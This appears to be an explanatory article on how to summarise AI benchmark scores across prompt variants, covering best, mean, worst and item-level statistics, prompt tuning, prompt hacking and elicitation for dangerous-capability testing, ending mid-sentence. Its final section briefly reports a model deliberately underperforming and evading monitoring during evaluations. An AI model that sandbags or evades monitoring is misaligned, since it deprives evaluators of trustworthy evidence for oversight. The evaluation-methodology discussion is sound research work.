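# Mean, Best-Case, Worst-Case and Percentile Scores Across Prompt Variants

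## Prompt variants and the ways to summarise a table of scores

A benchmark measures what an AI language model can do using a fixed set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually the share of questions the model answered correctly. This score often changes when an evaluator rewords the prompt, even if the meaning and the correct answers stay the same. An evaluator who tries twenty wordings has twenty scores for one model on one test, and has to decide which figure to publish. Some researchers favour the highest score, and others the average, the lowest, or a percentile (the score below which a given share of the wordings fall). The choice affects how capable a model appears, and sometimes which of two models appears better.

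### Items, templates and prompt variants

An item is a single question in a benchmark. Many researchers call the whole set of questions a "benchmark", but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union.

Benchmark builders usually write a template, a fixed instruction with a slot for each item, rather than a complete prompt for every item. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives many examples from LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks. One template is "Write a word that excludes the letter", followed by a slot for the letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" produces a second template for the same task. The two templates are prompt variants, which are different wordings or formats of the same request that should have the same correct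 answer.

Reworded prompts have to be checked for validity. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write about 5,000 rewordings of benchmark instructions, then checked them by hand. About 90% of the rewordings were valid for LMentry and about 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The team discarded the rest.

Valid variants can still produce very different scores. The model Flan-T5-XL got 19% of the items right when the instruction used "excludes" and 81% when it used "lacks". The same edit lowered the score of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%, so neither word is always better. Punctuation can matter as much. Nous-Hermes, another open model, rose from 4% to 65% on a similar instruction when a colon replaced the final full stop. Mizrahi and colleagues picked these pairs because the differences were large, and the models are small and old by now, so the pairs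 are weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

Scores would vary somewhat even without rewording, because many systems add randomness when they generate an answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by comparing pairs of answers. Four models each gave five answers to each of seven equivalent wordings of every question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of its questions correctly under any wording.

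### The score table

The results of a test with many prompts fit in a grid with one row per prompt variant and one column per item. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, supply a convenient notation. Suppose there are *I* prompt templates and *J* items. The cell $Y_{ij}$ holds 1 if the model answers item *j* correctly under prompt *i*, and 0 if it does not. The score of prompt *i* is the average of its row:

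$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}$$

An ordinary benchmark score is one such $S_i$, from a table with a single row. Filling the whole table takes $I \times J$ answers from the model, so a test with 100 templates takes as much computation as 100 ordinary runs. This is one reason single-row tables remain common.

Given the row scores, the simplest summaries are the highest, the average and the lowest. Mizrahi and colleagues named the first two MaxP (maximum performance) and AvgP (average performance). They did not define a minimum, but it follows the same pattern:

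$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i S_i \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} S_i \qquad \text{MinP} = \min_i S_i$$

The spread is the difference between MaxP and MinP. Mizrahi and colleagues also proposed a combined performance score, which rewards a high maximum and penalises a large gap between the maximum and the average.

### The order of aggregation

All three formulas average over items first and compare prompts afterwards. They are template-level statistics. An evaluator can also work in the opposite order: go down each column, take the worst or best result that any prompt produced for that item, and only then average over the items. This gives two item-level statistics:

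$$\text{item-level worst} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \min_i Y_{ij} \qquad \text{item-level best} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_i Y_{ij}$$

Both the template-level minimum and the item-level worst are called the "worst case", and writers often don't say which one they mean. The template-level minimum is the lowest score that any one prompt gets over the whole test. The item-level worst is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording. It can be lower than the score of any single prompt because it combines failures from different prompts. It is the score the model would get if the most damaging wording were chosen separately for each question, whether by bad luck or by an opponent.

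For any complete table the statistics fall in a fixed order:

item-level worst ≤ template-level minimum ≤ mean ≤ template-level maximum ≤ item-level best

On each item, the worst result over all prompts is no better than the result of any particular prompt, so the average of the worst results cannot exceed any prompt's score, including the lowest. This gives the first inequality. The same argument with "best" in place of "worst" gives the last, and the two in the middle hold for any list of numbers. The mean appears only once in the chain because averaging rows and then columns gives the same result as averaging columns and then rows.

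A small table shows how far the two orders can diverge. A model answers five items under four prompts:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Worst result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | item-level worst 0% |
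| Best result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | item-level best 80% |

The model scores 60% under every prompt, so the maximum, mean and minimum are all 60% and the spread is zero. These template-level statistics show no effect of wording, but wording does change which items the model answers correctly. It answers no item correctly under all four prompts, and four items correctly under at least one. If all four rows instead read 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the template-level statistics would be the same, but the item-level worst and best would both be 60%, because the model would answer the same questions correctly every time.

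### The same pattern in real results

Published results show a milder form of this cancellation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, with randomness in the models' answers turned off. Average accuracy over the paraphrases was typically within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording and always within 7.3. Results on individual questions varied much more. Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 62.7% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and averaged 58.3% over the paraphrases. The average changed little because gains on some problems offset losses on others, but for nearly 48% of the problems, the model's answers to different wordings received conflicting labels. On the two factual benchmarks, conflicts also included switches from a wrong answer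 to no answer, because declining to answer had its own label.

Models with similar ordinary scores can therefore have quite different columns. In Faghih and colleagues' later study, four models scored within 2.8 points of one another on GSM8K and had nearly the same item-level best scores, but their item-level worst scores differed by up to 11.1 points. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar inconsistency between results on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Results for a given question were less consistent on the argument task, where more of the variation lay within questions and less between them.

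Item-level statistics have been used for some years under several names. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an early broad comparison of models, listed a robustness score of this kind beside ordinary accuracy. In its worked example, robustness is 0.551 and accuracy is 0.571. Faghih and colleagues call the item-level worst "reliable capability" and the item-level best "maximum capability" in their July paper, but use "reliable share" and "latent share" in their October paper.

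*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "worst" and "best" and relates both to the published score. The item-level worst is accuracy on the original wording minus the share of questions that the model got right originally but wrong under at least one variant. The item-level best is the original accuracy plus the share that it got wrong originally but right under at least one variant. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on GSM8K, the original score was 93.4%, the worst 38.2% and the best 99.2%. Across eight models and three benchmarks, worst and best differed by an average of 74.7 points.

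That distance is much larger than the one Faghih and colleagues report. On GSM8K, the gap between item-level worst and best was somewhere between 20 and 24 points for their typical model, and at least 61 points for every model that Thakur and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the variants also differed, and that probably matters more. Faghih and colleagues used paraphrases in different styles and tones, typically seven to ten per question. Thakur and colleagues used an average of about 20 variants per problem, including versions rewritten as a computer program, told from the point of view of a farmer or a detective, or broken into a series of smaller questions.

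An example from Thakur and colleagues suggests some caution about item-level worst-case scores. The problem asks for the total thickness of four books, and Phi-4 solved it when the request was made more polite or addressed to an artist. It failed on the version made of smaller questions, replying that it had too little information. That complaint may have been fair, because the paper prints the version only in abridged form, and the printed lines contain questions but no measurements. Language models checked the variants in this study, and the researchers had not compared those checks with human judgement. A faulty variant has a limited effect on a mean, where it is one result among many, but it is enough to make an item count as a failure in an item-level worst-case score. That score means little unless the evaluator also reports which variants went into it and who checked them.

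### Tables without shared rows

How the variants were made sometimes determines the order of aggregation. A template applies to every item, so each row of the table represents one instruction used throughout the test. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, object that chatbot users rarely write this way. Their requests mix the instruction with the details of the case, and one request may have nothing in common with the next. Cao and colleagues therefore wrote ten paraphrases of each request, took the worst and best results for that request, and averaged the worst and best results separately over all requests.

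In a test like this, the rows have no meaning. The fourth paraphrase of a request for a story and the fourth paraphrase of a request for customer service share only a number. Shuffling the paraphrases within each column would change the row scores even though the model stayed the same, so a template-level minimum computed from those rows would be arbitrary. Shuffling would not change the item-level statistics or the mean.

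The columns may also differ in length. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, some problems had 3 valid variants and others had 92. An evaluator computing the mean then has to choose whether to pool all the answers or average within each problem first. Pooling gives more weight to the problems that were easy to reword, while averaging within each problem first gives every problem the same weight.

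### Two invented models

When the rows do stand for shared templates, an example with two made-up models shows why the choice of template-level statistic matters. Each model answers the same benchmark under five prompts. Each model's scores are listed from its best prompt to its worst, and the best prompt may differ between the two models.

| | Scores on five prompts | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
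| Model A | 90, 85, 60, 50, 40% | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| Model B | 75, 74, 72, 70, 69% | 75% | 72% | 69% |

Model A leads by 15 points on the maximum, but Model B leads by 7 on the mean and 29 on the minimum. These row scores only bound the item-level figures. A's item-level worst is at most 40% and its item-level best is at least 90%, while B's worst is at most 69% and its best is at least 75%. As in the table of four prompts and five items, the true worst could be much lower and the true best much higher.

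Whether A or B is the better model depends on how it will be used, because each column suits a different use. Mizrahi and colleagues intend the maximum for a developer who builds a product around one fixed instruction and can look for a good one, and the average for companies that present a new model and want to show how it handles rewording. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises evaluators to pick the statistic that matches their objective, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for risk assessment. A member of the public types whatever comes to mind, while somebody who wants dangerous help from a model may try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works. Much of the disagreement over which figure to report is about who chooses the prompt in the situation that the score should describe.

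## Reporting the best prompt when developers tune the prompt

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes one set of instructions and uses it for every customer. For example, a program that reads delivery notes puts each note into the same template, which the customer never sees. Before launch, the company's engineers try several wordings and keep the one that works best. The model may do badly under the other wordings, but the product won't use them. On this view, the maximum score across prompts is the one that matters, because nobody will ship a product with the shared, untuned prompt.

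The relevant maximum is the template-level one, because a product with a fixed template cannot change its wording from question to question.

### One prompt for all models or one for each

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the software company SAP, makes a detailed case for tuning prompts before comparing models. It distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A model-centric evaluation gives every model the same prompt, on the assumption that a good model should cope with any reasonable instruction. In an application-centric evaluation, each model gets its own prompt because the developer can adjust it.

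The model-centric score of a model *M* is its ordinary benchmark score under a shared template, $P_{\text{static}}$. The application-centric version adds a step before the scoring:

$$P^*_M = F_{\text{opt}}(P_{\text{static}},\ M,\ x^{\text{train}},\ x^{\text{valid}})$$

$F_{\text{opt}}$ is a prompt optimiser, a program that searches for the prompt on which a given model scores highest. It starts from the shared template and uses two sets of practice questions. The evaluator then computes the score as before, with $P^*_M$ in place of $P_{\text{static}}$. The resulting ranking compares pairs of a model and a prompt, rather than models alone as in the first procedure.

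Sadjoli and colleagues compared the two procedures on five models from 2024, which they could not name for confidentiality reasons. Three of their eight datasets were public, and the other five came from business tasks such as routing requests to a digital assistant and extracting data from delivery notes. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the critic, suggesting new instructions based on small batches of training questions. The optimiser adopted a suggestion only if it raised the score on up to 100 validation questions.

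They measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number that switch. *T* and *U* are the numbers of pairs tied in only the first and only the second ranking, respectively. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 when as many pairs switch as keep their order. Five models make ten pairs. On GSM8K, five pairs kept their order after tuning, four switched and one had been tied before, so tau was 1/√90, or about 0.11. The average over the eight datasets was 0.23. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 would mean that six of the ten pairs kept their order and four switched.

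On one dataset, where the model plays a consultant answering questions about company products, Model C fell from first to last and Model E rose from fourth to first. On the routing task, the ranking barely changed, with a tau of 0.95.

Some of this reshuffling is probably chance. The five models started within 4.4 points of one another on GSM8K, which had 300 test questions, and the consultant task had only 74. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once, so they could not say how much the result would vary between runs. Two datasets have further problems. The database-query test set consisted of all 56 available examples, including those used for tuning. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the published table of tuned scores repeats the GSM8K figures, though the ranking described in the text evidently came from other numbers. Leaving out both datasets gives an average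 tau of 0.25, so the main result does not depend on them.

A few changes are too large to be chance. Tuning raised Model D from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K and Model B from 24.6% to 73.1% on the delivery notes. One of Model D's answers shows how this can happen. The question was how many trees a man has left. The model correctly worked out 91, but wrote in its last sentence that he had 91 trees left "after 10 years". The marking program took the last number in the response, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end.

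Model D could do this arithmetic all along, so a ranking that counts this fault against it is a poor ranking of mathematical ability. The ranking is also of little use for choosing a model, because a developer would find and fix such a fault in an afternoon. The example therefore supports tuning the prompt even for readers who aren't building a product, although it supports improving the marking program equally well.

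### How much tuning the gain requires

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) used the same simple prompts for every model to encourage developers to make models that work without "model-specific incantations". *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that policy affects the scores. It tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods. The first was HELM's usual prompt, and the second put the same instruction into a more structured layout. The third used that layout and also asked the model to reason step by step. The last two used optimisers, one to search for good worked examples to include and the other to search for examples and instructions together.

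| Method | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| Structured layout | 61.4% | 138 |
| Layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| The two optimisers | 66.3% | about 1,740 and 1,820 |

(A token is a word or piece of a word, and developers usually pay by the token.)

With the best method for each model, the average gain over HELM's prompt was about 6 points. Nearly all of it came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the optimisers added only a tenth of a point while making the prompts much longer. One shared prompt with that request would have captured most of the gain, so the result is good evidence against the plain shared prompt but weak evidence for tuning each model separately. Optimisers can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% after the search over examples and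 instructions, compared with 64.7% under HELM's prompt.

The gain may be smaller for newer models, many of which reason before they answer without being told to. OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only one of the six models that Aali and colleagues classed as a reasoning model, gained 2.3 points, while the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6.

Rankings shifted on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, a difference well outside the margins of error. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% under HELM's prompt. When each model had its best prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%. The new order means little because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, but the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead would matter to a hospital choosing between the two models.

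### Models that respond differently to tuning

More recent models still differ in how much they gain from prompt tuning. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave eight models chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Every model started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Six optimisers then revised the prompt, some by rewriting the instruction, some by adding solved puzzles and some by doing both. The tuning used 559 puzzles and the final test used another 559.

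Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% and overtaking two models that had started more than 5 points ahead. The table gives the scores of these three models, averaged over three runs. A dash means the optimiser found no better prompt and returned the original.

| | Untuned | BFS | BRS | COPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
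|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% | 29.1% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 23.2% | – | 31.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 28.9% | 30.6% | – | 32.2% | 29.9% | 32.7% |

With each model's best optimiser, Flash Lite leads Muse Spark by about 1 point, which is within the variation between runs. The evidence that tuning improved Flash Lite is much stronger, because four different optimisers raised its score above 32%. Flash Lite also cost about a tenth as much per call as either rival under the original prompt. A company that chose a model by untuned scores alone would have paid about ten times as much per call for one that did no better than Flash Lite after tuning.

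Good prompts often fail to transfer between models, which is another reason to tune separately for each one. When Lesort and colleagues gave Flash Lite's best prompt to the seven other models, five did worse than with the original instruction. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) reports a similar result for classification tasks. Four tuned prompts significantly helped Google's Gemma 3 12B on the group of examples that was hardest for it, but none of the four gains held up on either of two other models. A shared prompt that was developed on one model may therefore favour that model.

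Gains from prompt tuning can also fail to transfer between tasks. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against a chess engine, and the tuned prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves. The case for reporting the maximum depends on the benchmark resembling the application. If it doesn't, a developer will have to tune again on the real task, and the tuned benchmark score is only a rough guide to the result.

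### Finding the best prompt and scoring it

The maximum is harder to measure than to define, because the search for a good prompt uses up test questions. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. This selection bias can be as large as the improvement an optimiser reports. In one of Marchenko and Somov's tests, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would have produced a gain of about 2.7.

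The usual remedy is to divide the questions into training, validation and held-out sets. The optimiser learns from the training questions, for example by analysing the model's mistakes or copying solved questions into the prompt. It then compares the candidate prompts on the validation questions and keeps the best. The evaluator scores that prompt on the held-out questions, which were not used to choose it. This is the score to publish, though it may be lower than the validation score. For GSM8K, Sadjoli and colleagues used 200 training, 300 validation and 300 held-out questions.

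Test scores can still influence selection after the prompts are tuned. Aali and colleagues kept the test items away from both optimisers, but then used test scores to identify each model's best prompting method. Lesort and colleagues likewise chose the best of six optimisers by their scores on the test puzzles. The effect on Aali and colleagues' average was small, since it is 66.2% when every model gets the step-by-step prompt and 66.6% when each gets its best overall method. The effect matters more when two models score nearly the same, as Flash Lite and Muse Spark did. A stricter evaluator would also choose the method on the validation items.

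Some evaluators have a fixed pool of paraphrases and only need to find the best one in it. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models with a staged search, because running every paraphrase on every item would have cost too much. It went as follows:

1. Run all the paraphrases, roughly 175 per task, on 10 items.
2. Run the 100 best on another 10 items.
3. Run the 10 best on all the remaining items, and take the highest score as the estimate of MaxP.

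For a task with 100 items, a full search would need 17,500 answers from the model. The staged search needs 3,550, with 1,750 in the first round, 1,000 in the second and 800 in the third, but it makes some mistakes. A prompt that gets 70% of items right in the long run will get five or fewer of its first ten right about 15% of the time. Most good prompts should survive the first cut, which is lenient, but the second keeps only one prompt in ten, based on at most 20 items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that when several prompts have similar averages, small fluctuations can change their order.

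Missing the best prompt makes the estimate too low. The last step pushes the estimate up, because the search picks the winner on the same items used to score it. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on a new set of items, which would add a fourth round to the staged search. Developers don't necessarily need to find the single best prompt. If ten prompts are nearly tied for the top score, any of them will do, provided that the published score comes from new items.

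### Prompt hacking

The main objection to reporting the maximum is that it resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and publishes the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. Every published number is real, but readers do not know how many others the researcher discarded. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) applies the comparison to researchers who use language models to analyse data, and notes that they may engage in prompt-hacking without realising.

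Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, looked for signs of the same thing on MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find other texts with a similar meaning, and many of them accept a short instruction along with the text. MTEB publishes one score per task, and a model's developers can supply the prompt that produces it. The two researchers tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, using about 40 prompts per task written by language models, and compared the resulting scores with the published ones.

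Most of the models had published scores above the median of the new prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and stress that it can be innocent, since a developer may publish the prompt that worked best during development.

Their evidence shows that the published scores tend to be better than a typical prompt would give, but it does not show why. A developer's carefully written prompt might beat most machine-written ones without any selection. Some of the published scores were also much too low. The three BGE models used the instruction "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, including tweet classification, and their published scores on several tasks were near the bottom of the range. This suggests that their developers were not trying to game the leaderboard, since they would have fixed the instruction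 first.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then simulated how prompt selection could change the ranking. In one simulation, a single party chooses all the prompts, giving one model its best prompt and the other five their worst. Any of the six models can then reach or come very close to first place, including bge-small, which normally ranks near the bottom. This is an upper limit on manipulation. Nobody controls competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard, but a researcher who compares a new model with older ones in a paper controls the prompts for all of them.

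The milder simulation gives one model its best prompt and leaves the others with their published ones, and its effects are much smaller. In the main text, bge-large rises from fifth place to third, but when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeated the ranking on 1,000 resampled sets of tasks and prompts, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. The largest improvement was for bge-small, from 5.6 to 4.2, and the two leading models kept their places throughout. A developer who tunes only their own prompt can therefore gain about one place among closely matched models. Most of the distortion in the extreme case's ranking comes from giving competitors bad prompts.

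That result also casts doubt on comparisons with untuned models. A company that spends a month tuning the prompt for its new model but runs its rivals' models on a default prompt has done a weaker version of what the first simulation describes. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that a developer who tries a few prompts can gain up to 10 points at almost no cost. For someone building a search engine, those points are a real improvement. But the tuned score is misleading on a leaderboard beside models whose prompts were not tuned, with no note of how many prompts the developer tried.

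### Equal budgets and fresh items

Defenders of reporting the maximum can accept most of this objection. They reply that everyone should tune with the same budget, disclose it, and take the published score from held-out items. These conditions separate legitimate use of a best prompt from prompt hacking.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, give this reply a precise form. They distinguish a question about the past, which prompt happened to score highest in this search, from a question about the future, how well a developer will do by running the same kind of search and deploying its result. The second is what a developer wants to know. Its answer belongs to the whole procedure of tuning and deploying, and it depends on the budget *B*:

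$$\theta_j(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_j(W^{\text{new}},\ \hat{a}_j(B; D))\big]$$

In this formula *D* is the set of items used for tuning, $\hat{a}_j(B; D)$ is the prompt that the optimiser returns for model *j* after using the budget, and $\mu_j$ is that prompt's expected score on a new item $W^{\text{new}}$. The average runs over new items, tuning sets and the optimiser's randomness. A prompt that did well on the tuning items by luck no longer inflates the score, because that luck does not carry over to new items. Plotting $\theta_j(B)$ against the budget also shows whether a model scores well from the start or only after a long search.

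To approximate this, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN. After tuning, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate pool of items. The evaluator repeatedly splits this pool in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the prompts. The average over all splits is the estimate, and a resampling procedure gives its margin of error. In tests with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, scoring the winning prompt on the same items used to select it could overstate its performance, and the choice of reporting method sometimes changed whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

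In its main form, SIREN produces a score closer to an average over the shortlisted prompts than to the maximum. Its weighting formula, at the setting Zhang and colleagues used, gives a prompt with 80% accuracy only about 1.2 times the weight of one with 60%. They acknowledge that the score may not match that of the prompt the optimiser would return. A developer who will deploy the single best prompt can measure its performance more directly with a plain held-out test, though this gives less information about how the result would vary.

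Equal budgets are also hard to define. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares optimisers by starting each from the same prompt, giving it the same data and allowing it at most 250 calls. An evaluator could apply the same rule when comparing models, but models differ in what a call costs. In the chess study, Muse Spark wrote about 8,200 tokens per answer and Flash Lite wrote 14, so the same number of calls to Muse Spark cost ten times as much. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to equalise calls or spending. Lesort and colleagues used each optimiser's recommended settings and did not equalise the budgets.

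The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the budget. In the chess results, Flash Lite beats both rivals when all three models are tuned with SIMBA but loses to both when they are tuned with GEPA. Using one optimiser for all models brings back a form of the shared-prompt problem, because the optimiser may suit some models better than others. Trying several optimisers on each model and choosing among them on validation items is closer to what a well-funded developer would do. This costs more, but prompt searches are fairly cheap. Aali and colleagues' most expensive search cost less than $10, and the whole chess study cost about $800.

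Asking for disclosure is easier. *Prompt-Hacking* repeats a recommendation that researchers report how many prompts failed and what they were. Aali and colleagues, who worry that their results could encourage people to game leaderboards, suggest that evaluators report their search budgets. Readers can then at least tell how many attempts a high score took.

Whatever their budget, developers need questions with known answers to choose a prompt, and many users have few or none. For this reason, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of researchers who use language models to label texts, treats its best-prompt results as an optimistic scenario. On some of its tasks, the best prompt beat the average prompt by 5 points or more. For researchers without enough labelled examples to find the best prompt, the study recommends the average over all reasonable prompts as the better forecast.

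## Reporting the best result as an estimate of dangerous capability

A company tuning a prompt looks for the highest score because its product will use the winning prompt. Safety evaluators also look for the highest score, but they do so to predict what someone else might do. They want to know whether a model could help a person break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and that person can reword the request if the first answer doesn't help. If a model gives useful help under 10 of 200 wordings, its 5% average may seem reassuring, but someone who tries all 200 will get the help.

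The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. Wrongly calling a model dangerous leads to restrictions that delay its release or hinder legitimate users. If an evaluator wrongly calls it harmless, the developer may release it without safeguards, and nobody can recall it once its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, have been published.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and rewording the prompt is only part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The maximum score over a set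 of prompt variants can therefore be well below the best the model can do.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the role of elicitation in Google DeepMind's approach to misuse. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level at which the model would make severe harm significantly easier, and tests the model on tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. If the model does badly, the developer can make an "inability safety case", arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and so needs no special safeguards. This argument fails if the model did badly only because the testers prompted it poorly.

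Shah and colleagues give three reasons to search hard for the best result before relying on it. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legitimately, can easily remove its safeguards by further training. Even without the weights, users may discover a technique after release that gets much more out of the model. An active search also makes it harder for a developer to present a model as safe after adjusting it to fail the test.

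No evaluator can try everything, so it helps to look at why each attempt failed. Some failures are superficial, such as when the model refused, got the answer format wrong, or received only half of the question because of a bug. A determined attacker would soon get past these, so the evaluator can fix the fault and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. Faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept may have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to overcome such failures on practice tasks but let them stand on the final test. Other failures come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens. The evaluator can correct these one by one, or deal with the most common ones on the practice tasks and accept the rest. The final score is then partly a forecast of what a moderate amount of further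 work would achieve, and it can be higher than any score the model got.

### Refusals in a capability test

The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's most capable models, show how much refusals, a superficial kind of failure, can affect a score. OpenAI published each score both as marked and with every refusal counted as a success, and compared both versions with an indicative threshold based on the performance of human experts.

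| Test | Score as marked | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge of the steps in making a biological threat | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes whether Astra reaches the threshold only on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra got 38 right, and the adjustment also counts the 16 it refused as correct. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold. Guessing among four options would have given it about four, for a total of 70%, while answering them as well as it answered the rest would have given it about 86%. Leaving refused questions out of the calculation also gives about 86%, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio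 used that method in its own tests of Astra. OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, and treated the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version was still well below the capability needed to run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the same tasks, so the evidence of what the model is unable to do comes only from the helpful-only version.

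The helpful-only version does not always score higher. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI published the higher score, so it took the maximum over versions of the model rather than over prompts.

### How much effort is enough

Shah and colleagues say evaluators should put in enough effort to find the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach by prompting the model, training it further or letting it compute for longer. They admit that this gives no clear stopping point, since there is always some way to do a little better. Evaluators could be conservative and put in more quality-adjusted effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this would probably be excessive and take time better spent on other safety work. They leave open how much effort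 is right.

The European Union has adopted a similar standard. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code was expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Its third appendix commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in the scenario under study could, and give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use.

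The appendix gives more detail about resources but doesn't specify a number of prompts or a statistic. It recommends that evaluation teams have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most risks.

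Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when the company's own testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Testing more rewordings of a prompt may not help, because the model could deliberately do badly on all of them.

The AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in technical skill, computing power, and whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers. A test that matches a lone amateur's effort may fall far short of what a well-funded group could do. Evaluators who conclude that a model is "not capable" therefore need to state which kind of attacker they had in mind.

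### The best score as a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator tries a set of methods *E*, and an attacker could use any method in a set *A*. Each method *m* has a long-run score *S(m)*. If the attacker could use everything that the evaluator tried, then

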